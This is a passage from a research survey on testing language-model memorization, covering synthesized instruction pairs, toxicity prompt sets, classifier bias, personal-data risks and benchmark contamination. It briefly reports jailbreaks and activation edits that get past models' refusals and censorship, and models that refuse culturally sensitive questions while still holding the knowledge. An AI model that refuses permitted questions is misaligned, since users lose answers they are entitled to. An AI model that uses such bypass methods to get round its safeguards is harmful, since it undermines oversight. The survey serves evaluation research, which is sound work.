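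Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the synthesized pairs had brought in benchmark questions. They counted a benchmark item as contaminated if a substring of it appeared in the training data, and counted with and without the pairs. Across nine benchmarks with 36,461 items, the pairs added three contaminated items, two from MMLU and one from ARC. The original web text contained many more, including 144 of the 3,270 items in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

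This is good evidence that the synthesizer did not copy benchmark questions, but exact matching cannot find paraphrased ones. It also cannot detect training on a benchmark's format, which may raise scores even if the model has not memorized any items. A tester who uses this method has to check separately that no request reveals its expected response.

Many synthesized responses are wrong. In an evaluation by Cheng and colleagues of pairs from the general web texts, GPT-4 rated 77.5% of the responses accurate and human evaluators rated 75.5% accurate. In one published example, an audiobook reviewer is "happy to say" that they finished the book, but the synthesized question asks why they did not finish it, and the response gives the narrator as the reason. Errors like this may be tolerable in training data, but in a test they would make a model's correct answer look like a failure to remember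 the text.

The audiobook question is also impossible to answer without seeing the review. A memory test can't show the model the source, so every request must make sense by itself. *FineInstructions* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier synthetic questions such as "What club does Helen like?". It matches each document with six general instruction templates and fills them in to make standalone requests. It then keeps only as many pairs as fit within the document's own length, about three on average.

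The passage also has to contain a usable answer. *NaturalReasoning* (2025) synthesized 2.8 million questions from pre-training text and could derive a reference answer from the text for 82% of them. About half of all the questions had reference answers of ten words or more, typically short summaries of the source. A tester can't score responses to these questions by looking for one word, and has to list in advance the points a response must include.

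### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

Researchers have also used instructions to test whether fine-tuning hides memorized text. *ALPACA AGAINST VICUNA* (Kassem, Mahmoud et al., 2024) compared base models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The main base model was the first Llama. Meta had not released its training data, so the paper used passages from RedPajama, a public reconstruction of that data.

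They sampled 15,000 passages, 1,000 at each of three lengths (200, 300 and 500 tokens) from each of five domains: computer code from GitHub, scientific papers from arXiv, books, and the web collections C4 and Common Crawl. They also drew 3,000 passages from the web data used for Falcon and 16,000 from Dolma for the first OLMo. The first 33% of each passage served as the prefix and the other 67% as the text to recover. They based this split on WildChat, to resemble how people use chatbots.

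Kassem and colleagues ran ordinary prefix tests on the base and tuned models, and also gave the tuned models written requests for the same passages. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. The table gives the scores for 200-token passages. Alpaca and Vicuna are tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama.

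| Domain | Llama, prefix | Alpaca, prefix | Vicuna, prefix | Alpaca, request | Vicuna, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.315 | 0.294 | 0.311 | 0.362 | 0.327 |
| arXiv | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Common Crawl | 0.198 | 0.168 | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| C4 | 0.206 | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.213 | 0.200 |
| Books | 0.225 | 0.153 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.221 |

Alpaca scored below the base model in four of the five domains on the prefix test, but above it in all five when the prompts were requests. At least some of its low prefix scores therefore probably came from the form of the prompt, not from fine-tuning having removed memorized text. Vicuna's prefix scores were already close to the base model's, and requests raised them in only two domains. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations that people had shared. This difference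 may explain why Vicuna did better with a bare fragment of text, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The comparison favours the requests because Kassem and colleagues selected them for producing output close to the true passage. They did guard against giving the answer away, and for Alpaca the requests overlapped with the hidden text slightly less than the ordinary prefixes did. But the base model did not get the same requests, so the table does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt. Kassem and colleagues say that higher scores do not mean that tuned models reproduce more training data in general.

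The scores also partly reflect ordinary resemblance between texts. As a control, Kassem and colleagues tested their method on BookMIA, a set of passages from books inside and outside the training data. It scored 23.3 out of 100 on the seen passages and 16.7 on the unseen ones. If the two groups were equally predictable, exposure accounts for only 6.6 points. A ROUGE-L score of 0.2 (20 on this scale) is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized a particular passage.

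### One request in three forms

A tester can separate wording, format and content by giving the same model one item in three forms. The museum page's advice on brass lamps is too ordinary for this, so suppose that its answer ended with an unusual step: "and leave it overnight in cold nettle tea". Suppose also that a search finds this advice nowhere else in the training data. The three prompts are:

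1. **Original text.** The plain text of the page up to and including "How do I clean a brass lamp?", for the model to continue.
2. **Original request in a chat template.** The question "How do I clean a brass lamp?" as the user's message, followed by the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
3. **Paraphrased request.** "My old brass lantern is black with soot. What should I do?" in the same template.

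The second prompt puts the question into a chat and removes the rest of the page, and the third changes only the wording of the request. A tester can add a version of the first prompt that contains only the question, to find out whether removing the page or adding the chat format changes the output. The tester scores each output twice, first on whether it repeats the page's own sentence and then on whether it mentions the nettle tea in any wording.

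| Original text | Original request in template | Paraphrased request | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page's sentence | Other advice | Other advice | The model has memorized the wording but needs the page's format or surrounding text, or it cannot handle the template |
| Page's sentence | Page's sentence | Other advice | The model has memorized the wording, and the exact request triggers it in either format |
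| Nettle tea | Nettle tea | Nettle tea, in new words | The model has memorized the content and can use it apart from the page's wording |
| Other advice | Page's sentence | Other advice | The model's memory depends on the chat format, so it may have seen the pair in instruction data |
| Other advice | Other advice | Other advice | No evidence of memorization, although another prompt might still reveal it |

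If the model answers the paraphrase with the page's exact sentence, it has memorized the wording and can recall it from a new request. That isn't evidence that it can use the advice flexibly. To test this, the tester could then ask a question the sentence doesn't answer directly, such as which drink one could use on a sooty lamp.

One item is not enough, because a paraphrase may be awkward or the model may happen to choose different advice. A tester needs several hundred items, preferably with two or three paraphrases each, and should report how often each pattern occurs. The answers in the matching unseen set should be just as unusual.

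### When a base model fails on the template

The pattern in the table's first row is especially hard to interpret for a base model. A chat template uses special tokens and role names to show who wrote each message in a conversation. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) explains that base models are suited to plain text, while instruction-tuned models work better with this structure. If the special tokens never appeared in pre-training, a base model cannot have learned that an answer should follow them. It may continue with another question or with nonsense, even if it has memorized the page.

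Before testing memory, the tester can try the template on easy requests, such as asking for the capital of France. If the model answers these in plain text but not in the template, its failure on the lamp question is very weak evidence about what it remembers. A base model trained on instruction dialogues, like the micro language models, may pass this check easily.

For models that fail, the tester can write the exchange as plain text, with the labels "Question" and "Answer" and a few worked examples on unrelated subjects. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) similarly adapts the prompt format for seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, which wrote the user's next message in a conversation. The base models received the conversation in its natural format, and the tuned models received it with explicit instructions. Each model works in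 a familiar format this way, but any difference in their results may come from the prompts. Testing both models in both formats shows how much the format affects each one's results.

### The second body of data to search

A post-trained model may have memorized an answer from either its pre-training corpus or its post-training data. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, show that models can memorize fine-tuning data quickly. They fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Mistral models on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes, and ran prefix tests on those examples after each pass. Exact reproduction of 20-token continuations rose sharply in the first few passes, often before the models reached their best scores on the task. The effect is probably weaker when developers use a large dataset once, because small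 datasets and repeated passes encourage memorization, but it is still enough reason to search the post-training data.

The same text can also appear in both the pre-training and instruction-tuning data. *CLASS-IT* (2025) describes small models pre-trained on about 91 million words, 16 million of which overlap with the instruction-tuning data. The overlapping text comes from telephone conversations and Simple Wikipedia. The fine-tuning set for the 8-billion-parameter Tajik model includes Wikipedia rewritten as dialogue. Searching that set for an exact Wikipedia sentence could miss the rewritten version, and the tester would then attribute to pre-training something the model may have learned during fine-tuning.

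Often the post-training data cannot be searched. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tested whether chat models could write a plausible next user message. The post-training data was unavailable for every model tested, so the study could not rule out that template conventions in that data explained some of the results. The instruction-tuned OLMo that Kassem and colleagues used is easier to check because its developers identify its post-training data as the Tulu 2 mix and a cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

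It also helps to run all three forms on the base model. If the base model gives the nettle-tea advice when continuing plain text, it must have learned the advice before post-training. If only the post-trained model gives it, the advice may have come from the post-training data, or fine-tuning may have made an existing memory easier to reach. Searching that data can help decide between these explanations, if the search also covers rewritten versions of the page.

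## How are safety-sensitive prompts built from the corpus?

A tester can read a page to check whether it states a fact or contains a request. Choosing safety-sensitive prompts also requires judging harm, and no team can read a whole corpus to do that. Researchers therefore use a classifier to pick the prompts, and often use the same one to score the model's output. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) established this approach with about 100,000 prompts, which researchers still use.

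### From web sentences to prompts

Gehman and colleagues took their text from OpenWebText, a public corpus of about 8 million English documents that Reddit users had linked to. It imitates WebText, the unreleased corpus on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They built the prompts in four steps:

1. They split the corpus into sentences and dropped those shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024.
2. They scored each sentence from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.
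3. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale.
4. They cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second as the true continuation. They then scored each half separately.

Sampling evenly across the toxicity scale was necessary because only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents score 0.5 or higher. The finished set has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, averaging about 12 tokens. Toxicity is usually confined to one half of a sentence, so many of the non-toxic prompts come from sentences whose second half is toxic.

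Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They calculated the expected maximum toxicity, the score of the most toxic continuation averaged over prompts. They also calculated the toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher.

| Model | Maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
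|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web mode | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

These are worst-case measures, and they depend heavily on the number of samples. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2 could reach its 48% over 25 samples by producing a toxic continuation only 2.6% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ is about 0.48.

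Gehman and colleagues also found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus were toxic, although OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 63,000 of the documents had also appeared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted.

To test whether such text affects behaviour, they trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of either the least toxic or the most toxic documents. The least toxic documents lowered its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23, and the most toxic ones raised it to 0.77. None of these documents had supplied a prompt, so the increase probably came from a greater tendency to write toxic text in general, rather than from recalling the prompts' true continuations.

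### Recall or a general tendency

Results for the original models are harder to interpret because the models may have seen the true continuations during training. CTRL's training data included OpenWebText, so it had probably seen most of the prompts. For GPT-2, the prompts are a mixture of seen and unseen text, since a search for near-duplicates found at least 2.3 million documents in both OpenWebText and GPT-2's corpus, an overlap of about 29%. Gehman and colleagues suggest that models may be "memorizing" toxicity, but their scores can't show how often this happens.

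Checking each output against the corpus would help. Suppose that a prompt is the first half of a hostile comment in the training data.

| Model's continuation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The comment's true second half | Recall of this comment |
| Other hostile text that occurs word for word in the corpus | Recall of another document |
| Hostile text with no long match in the corpus | A general tendency to continue in a hostile tone |
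| Harmless text | No sign of either with this prompt |

The outputs in *RealToxicityPrompts* are too short for this check because short matches are weak evidence and common insults are formulaic. A tester should use longer passages and have the model generate at least 50 tokens.

The tester also needs comparable hostile comments that the model hasn't seen. Suppose the model produces toxic continuations for 300 of 1,000 seen prompts and 280 of 1,000 unseen ones, and 15 of the 300 toxic continuations to seen prompts contain long matches with the corpus. Most of the toxicity would then come from a general tendency rather than memorization. A harmful passage copied from the corpus would still matter, especially if it names a real person.

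A random sample probably contains few toxic passages that the model can reproduce. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) searched 10 million sentences from Dolma for text that the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo reproduces. It found 6,831 candidates, and 634 of them passed a check on what the model generated. If toxic text were as common among them as toxic documents are in OpenWebText, only about 13 of the 634 would be toxic. Starting with harmful passages that occur many times in the corpus should yield more toxic passages that the model reproduces.

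### Longer prompts and more kinds of harm

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 17 languages in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. They split whole documents instead of sentences, which gave 425,000 prompts averaging about 400 tokens. The documents came from the Pile and mC4, a multilingual web corpus. The prompts from the Pile can serve as a seen set for Pythia once a tester confirms that they are in the version of the Pile used to train it.

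Jain and colleagues found that toxicity increased with size among the Pythia models and levelled off at around 2.8 billion parameters. They compare this to the way larger models memorize more. The Pythia models share the same training data, so this is a good test of the effect of size. But larger models may also be better at matching the tone of a prompt. Comparing the models' outputs with the second halves of the Pile documents would help to distinguish this from memorization.

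Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft cover more kinds of harm in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They used GPT-4 Omni with a detailed prompt to label 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The labels cover hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. In each category, a page is labelled "safe", "topical" if it discusses the subject without promoting harm, or "toxic". For example, an article on suicide prevention would be topical.

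Mendu and colleagues' test set, HAVOC, consists of 10,376 snippets from these pages. A language model extracted the snippets and chose where to cut each one to make a toxic continuation as likely as possible. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families then continued the openings for up to 200 tokens, using greedy decoding. On average, 9.6% of safe openings led to toxic continuations, which Mendu and colleagues call "leaks". The rate was 12.3% for safe and topical openings combined, 76.2% for toxic openings, and 26.8% overall.

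The 76.2% is hard to interpret because the judge labelled the opening and continuation together. A toxic opening could make the whole text count as toxic even if the model added something harmless. The rate for safe openings doesn't have this problem, though the deliberately chosen cutting points make it higher than one would expect for ordinary web text. None of the six models has a public training corpus, so HAVOC can't show whether they recalled the original pages. A tester could check for recall by running HAVOC on a fully open model trained on one of the three sources and comparing the outputs with the removed endings.

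Papers from 2026 still use the older prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 99,442 of them and scored the outputs with Perspective. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gave 1,200 toxic ones to reasoning models, with system prompts that requested toxic text, forbade it, or only asked for a continuation.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports that most of the prompts are now unlikely to produce toxic responses, and attributes this to developers' post-training. Explicitly toxic prompts still draw toxic responses from some models. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 7B had a toxicity probability of 98% on such prompts, and instruction-tuned models such as Mistral 7B Instruct did better than their base versions. A low toxicity score for a current chatbot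 may therefore reflect post-training more than what the model learned from its corpus.

### The classifier decides what counts as harmful

A classifier's mistakes affect both which prompts enter a test and how the outputs score. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Because Jigsaw had retrained the classifier, the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, even though the text was the same. The top quarter of the toxicity scale, which had originally held 25,000 full sentences, now held only 5,228.

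Retraining the toxicity scorer also affected comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored stored outputs from HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 models. On its main toxicity measure, which ranks the least toxic model first, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. If a memorization test selected seen prompts by their 2020 scores and unseen prompts by later scores, the two sets would differ in toxicity even with the same cutoff.

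Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rescore text with it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed record. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers.

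They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its documentation. A 400-token English prompt has roughly 1,600 characters, so a tester who submitted it whole would get a score based on less than a third of it. Mendu and colleagues avoided this by cutting pages into 500-character pieces and using the highest score.

Some classifier errors mainly affect particular groups of speakers. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English (correlations of 0.16 for prompts and 0.21 for true continuations). This doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, but it fits other research on bias in these classifiers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. It also scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 for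 toxicity and its English equivalent 0.97. A test set selected by such scores could include harmless dialect and miss abuse in Hindi.

Quoted speech causes similar mistakes. A news report about a threat may repeat the threat, and a person answering an insult may quote it first. Perspective had no information about who was speaking or to whom. The GPT-4 Omni judge used for HAVOC can read a whole page, but Mendu and colleagues still attribute its weak results on hate and violence to pages that report hateful statements. In that category, on 491 pages labelled by experts, the experts agreed with 73% of the judge's toxic labels, and the judge found 61% of the pages they had labelled toxic.

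Across all categories, the same judge found 79% of the toxic pages, compared with 51% for Perspective. It is a better choice for varied web text, but a tester can't assume that the prompt will work on another model. The same prompt found 55% with Gemini 2 Flash and only 3% with a DeepSeek R1 model based on Llama. *TriEval* (2026) also replaces Perspective with a language model as judge, so that its results don't depend on changes to that service. This helps only if the judge stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service can change without a change of name, and that with open-weight guard models, whoever writes the prompt defines harm.

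A tester can reduce these problems by using one classifier to choose candidates and another to score the outputs, with human readers checking samples from both. The readers should include speakers of the dialects involved. They should also read some passages that the first classifier rejected, to find what it missed.

### What filters leave behind

Developers often filter harmful text out before training, and the harmful text that remains is not a representative sample of what they removed. mC4's developers dropped pages containing words from a blocklist. Jain and colleagues then found that, in nine languages, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the documents they checked contained toxic text. They added about 70,000 machine-translated prompts to make up for the shortage. These prompts can test how a model responds to toxicity in Czech or Korean, but the model's training data contained at most the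 originals, not the translations.

Word filters also leave some harmful text behind. Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1% of pages in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb as toxic, although both corpora use such filters. Explicit pornography dominates the toxic pages in unfiltered Common Crawl, while the sexual content that remains in C4 and FineWeb is more often suggestive. A seen set from a filtered corpus will therefore contain more indirect or unusual harm. Before sampling, a tester can roughly estimate what harmful text remains by counting harmful phrases with infini-gram, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) did for different parts of a pre-training mix.

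The discarded documents may be useful as unseen text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) trained OLMo further on Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. An OLMo model without that extra training should not have seen them, although a tester would need to search the corpus for copies that got in some other way. Because the filter sorts by toxicity, rejected documents are also more toxic than accepted ones. Comparing documents that narrowly failed the filter with those that narrowly passed would give better matched sets.

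Safety-sensitive prompts could also be built from text that was removed when a corpus was revised. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) describes a detoxified version of the data for BabyLM, a competition to train small models on limited text. A hostile sentence that occurs only in the old version is seen text for models trained on that version, but not for models trained on the new one. Filtering would also change the rest of the training data, so a difference in the models' scores would not isolate the effect of that one sentence.

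### When a model refuses

A toxicity classifier gives a polite refusal a low score, whether or not the model has memorized the harmful text. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined refusals to culturally sensitive questions across 26 models. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo refused more often as post-training progressed, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. The paper concludes that post-training keeps a model from expressing knowledge but does not erase it.

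This is plausible, but accuracy on the questions the model answers does not prove it. If a model refuses mainly the questions it would get wrong, its accuracy on the rest will rise even if it has forgotten some facts. A fairer comparison would give the base model the questions that the post-trained model refuses and count its correct answers, though this would show only what the model knew before post-training.

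Frank (2026) gives more direct evidence in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in nine open-weight models. When he removed the pattern of internal activity associated with political sensitivity, most of the models he tested gave accurate answers about the censored subjects, so those models must still have contained the facts. In one model family, refusals fell to zero over three generations while the answers became more slanted, so counting refusals would have made the newest generation look the most open.

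Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, may also reveal hidden knowledge. *HarmProfile* (2026) gathered more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 frontier models and found that harmfulness grew with capability. But without the training data, nobody can tell which of those outputs the models had memorized.

Starting with the base model is the simplest solution for a corpus-based test. A tester who also runs a post-trained version should count refusals, evasive answers, harmless answers and harmful answers separately. Measuring the probability of the true continuation also helps, but post-training can lower that probability too, so a low value doesn't show that the memorized text is gone.

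### Toxic language, hazardous knowledge and personal data

A single harm rate can hide large differences between kinds of harm. An insult is harmful because of its tone, dangerous instructions are harmful because they work, and a private telephone number is harmful because it belongs to a real person. A toxicity classifier may give a low score to calmly written instructions for a crime. Each kind of harm needs its own outcome measure and a harmless control.

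| Kind of prompt | Outcome measure | Evidence of recall | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language: first half of a hostile comment | Share of continuations that readers judge hostile | A long match with the comment's second half | Ordinary comments of similar length and date from the same forum |
| Hazardous knowledge: question about a dangerous procedure | Whether an expert finds the answer correct and detailed enough to be useful | A correct, unusual detail from the source page | A harmless procedure that is equally technical and equally common in the corpus |
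| Personal data: text that precedes a private detail | Disclosure of the true detail about the right person | The same disclosure, if the detail is hard to guess | Public details that are equally hard to guess, such as catalogue numbers |

These controls test whether a model recalls hazardous text differently from harmless text, so they don't replace the unseen set. If a model recalls 40% of the harmless technical details and 10% of the hazardous ones, and both appear equally often in the corpus, refusal may explain the difference. If it recalls 40% of both, being hazardous doesn't affect whether the model recalls a detail.

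Hazardous knowledge is the hardest of these to trace. A model may work out a dangerous procedure from harmless textbooks, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it saw the page the question came from. It may also write confident instructions that wouldn't work. A general harm classifier would probably flag them, but an expert would not count them as knowledge.

Personal details can be easier to test because many are close to random. The invented museum page, for example, gives the curator's home number as 555-0142. A tester could give the model the text up to "Ring Orrell at home on 555-" and compare the probabilities of all 10,000 possible endings. If every ending were equally likely to rank first, 0142 would do so by chance once in 10,000 tests. But models give higher probabilities to numbers that are common in their training text, so the tester should repeat the comparison with other surnames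 in the same sentence. If 0142 ranks first for those too, the result is little evidence that the model has memorised Orrell's number.

The tester also has to search for other copies of the number, for example in a public directory. Researchers who can train their own models can avoid exposing real people by adding biographies of invented people to the training text.

### Releasing the prompts

Publishing a safety-sensitive test set can spread the sensitive material it contains. Hartmann and colleagues released their Perspective scores with record identifiers instead of the texts, which other researchers can retrieve from the original datasets under those datasets' conditions. This reduces the spread of abusive text, but readers can still use the identifiers to find it, and some records may disappear.

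A corpus-based set could use the same method by listing document identifiers and the positions where each prompt begins and ends. This may not be enough to protect personal data. Even though the corpus is already public, a list of passages containing private numbers would make them easier to collect, and a list of prompts that extract the numbers from a model would be worse.

Redacting personal details protects people but removes the answers needed for scoring. One arrangement is to publish the prompts with names and numbers replaced, while a small group keeps the originals and runs the test for others. The group could publish total success rates without identifying which people's details a model disclosed. Publishing hashes of the answers instead would be unsafe, because there are so few possible telephone numbers that anyone could hash them all and look for a match.

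Pozzobon and colleagues warn that reading highly toxic text can cause lasting psychological harm. To protect annotators, testers can use automatic screening to reduce how much they read, and can stop adding examples once the estimates are precise enough. For hazardous instructions, testers can publish the category, the scoring rules and the results but give the questions only to approved researchers.

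## How does contamination distort these test sets?

An ordinary benchmark score is too high if the test questions were in the training data. In a comparison of seen and unseen items, contamination usually leads to an underestimate of how much the model has memorized, because it raises the score on the unseen items and narrows the gap.

Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 80% on seen items and 40% on unseen ones, but a fifth of the "unseen" items were in fact in the training data. If the model does as well on those as on the rest of the seen material, the unseen score will read

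0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%,

and the gap will shrink from 40 points to 32. Whatever share of the unseen set is mislabelled, the gap shrinks by that share. A tester who can estimate the share, for example by checking a random sample of unseen items much more thoroughly, can work backwards to the true unseen score: (48% − 0.2 × 80%) / 0.8 = 40%.

### What can leak

A test item can leak into the training data in several forms. For the question about the building in which the Harrow Lane Lamp Museum opened, they would be:

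- **The input alone.** Somebody asks the question on a forum and nobody answers.
- **The input with its answer.** A quiz page has the question followed by "a herring cannery".
- **Other examples of the same task.** The quiz page asks about other museums but not this one.
- **A near-duplicate or paraphrase.** The quiz page has the question and answer in other words, or in Danish.

*Excess Separability* (2026) also lists two other forms of contamination, source documents that appear without any test question and later discussions of a benchmark, and notes that different forms inflate scores by different amounts. In a test set built from a corpus, the tester wants the model to have seen the source documents for the seen set.

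Researchers disagree about which leaks to call contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count a leak only if it gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item, so inputs without answers and other examples of the task don't qualify. Their taxonomy sorts the remaining leaks by how the leaked copy differs from the test set. The copy may contain only some of the examples (selection), scatter them among other documents (distribution), leave out part of each one (masking), change the wording (noising) or add material (augmenting).

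Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) count inputs alone as contamination, and in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* they measured how much the answers add to its effect. They trained GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, from scratch on three versions of a 3.3-billion-token sample from the Pile: the plain sample, the sample plus the test texts, and the sample plus the test texts with their prompts and correct answers. They trained the model three times on each version and averaged the scores.

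| Test | Plain sample | With test texts | With texts, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive or negative reviews (accuracy, %) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (accuracy, %) | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage (word overlap with the answer) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, news summaries (word overlap with the reference) | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

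The answers clearly mattered on SQuAD and the summaries, where adding them raised scores well above those from the texts alone. The results on SST-2 (two possible answers) and MMLU (four) are weak evidence, because the plain model did no better than guessing on either, and on MMLU none of the models did.

As the leaked material was repeated more often, scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD rose at first, began to fall at around ten copies, and at 20 copies were sometimes below those of the plain model. Word overlap on the summaries kept rising. Jiang and colleagues caution that the turning point may depend on the size of the model and corpus, and that the pattern doesn't hold for every dataset. Still, a tester who groups factual questions by frequency shouldn't assume that accuracy will rise with frequency, as verbatim copying tends to.

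### Practice at the task

Jiang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on similar examples from outside the test, so some of the gains could have come from practice at the task. Palavalli and colleagues added this control. They continued pre-training GPT-2 Large on either the test items or an equal number of other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned every model on a third set of items. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on SQuAD and the Children's Book Test (CBT), a multiple-choice test about story excerpts.

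| Form of the added items | SQuAD, test items added | SQuAD, other items added | CBT, test items added | CBT, other items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53.4 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Scattered among web pages | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 42.9 |
| Answers rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| Passage removed | 38.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 40.8 |

With fine-tuning alone, the model scored 41.8% on SQuAD and 19.4% on CBT. Adding the SQuAD test items raised the SQuAD score by 11.6 points, but adding other SQuAD items raised it by 10.7, so less than a point came from the test items themselves. On CBT, adding the test items raised the score by about eight points more than adding other CBT items did. Rewriting the answers hardly reduced the gain on SQuAD, although an exact search for the original answers could miss many of the rewritten ones.

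Palavalli and colleagues tested only one model, and they added this material at the end of pre-training, when it may have more influence than text mixed in throughout. Still, their result suggests that format can distort the comparison between seen and unseen questions. If both sets have the same format, practice on quizzes raises both scores and may leave the gap between them about the same. If only the seen questions resemble the quizzes in the training data, practice widens the gap, and a tester could mistake familiarity with quizzes for memory of facts.

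### Reworded items in an open corpus

Reworded test items are common in real training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of OLMo 3's pre-training data and all of its Instruct version's post-training data for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark items. A training example counts as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They retrieved the training texts closest in meaning to each item and had Gemini models judge which were duplicates.

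Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest matches in each dataset. So did 75.9% of the harder problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as different. If errors were independent, even a 1% error rate would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates. However, a second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors, and the first judge also missed some real duplicates. The MBPP conclusion is safe because about 40% of the closest candidates were duplicates.

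The definition is also too broad for a memorization test. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The problem counted as its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both, but few people would say that a model trained on the second had seen the first.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning OLMo 3 on versions of half the items in a benchmark and testing it on both halves. One benchmark was a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 66.0% of them. After training on new stories with the same underlying logic as half the mysteries, it solved 85.8% of that half and 86.2% of the other. Because both scores rose by about 20 points, a tester comparing only the two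 halves would find no gap and might conclude that the training had no effect. Training on texts that were merely similar to the mysteries barely changed the score.

Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 points on the other, a gap of 14.2 points. With reworded solutions, the gains were 8.7 and 7.2 points, a gap of only 1.5 points.

These models trained on the duplicates and on worked reasoning from a stronger model, so they may have learned how to approach a type of problem. In a more realistic run, duplicates made up 500 of 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the mysteries than models trained without duplicates. For OLMo 3, part of that difference arose because the comparison model's score fell.

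This problem is most serious for instruction-format prompts that call for a method, because a method learned from one item works on others. A reworded fact mostly affects questions about that fact. For example, learning that one museum opened in a cannery doesn't help a model answer questions about another museum.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this. A search of the pre-training corpus alone would not have found those copies.

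### How n-gram decontamination works

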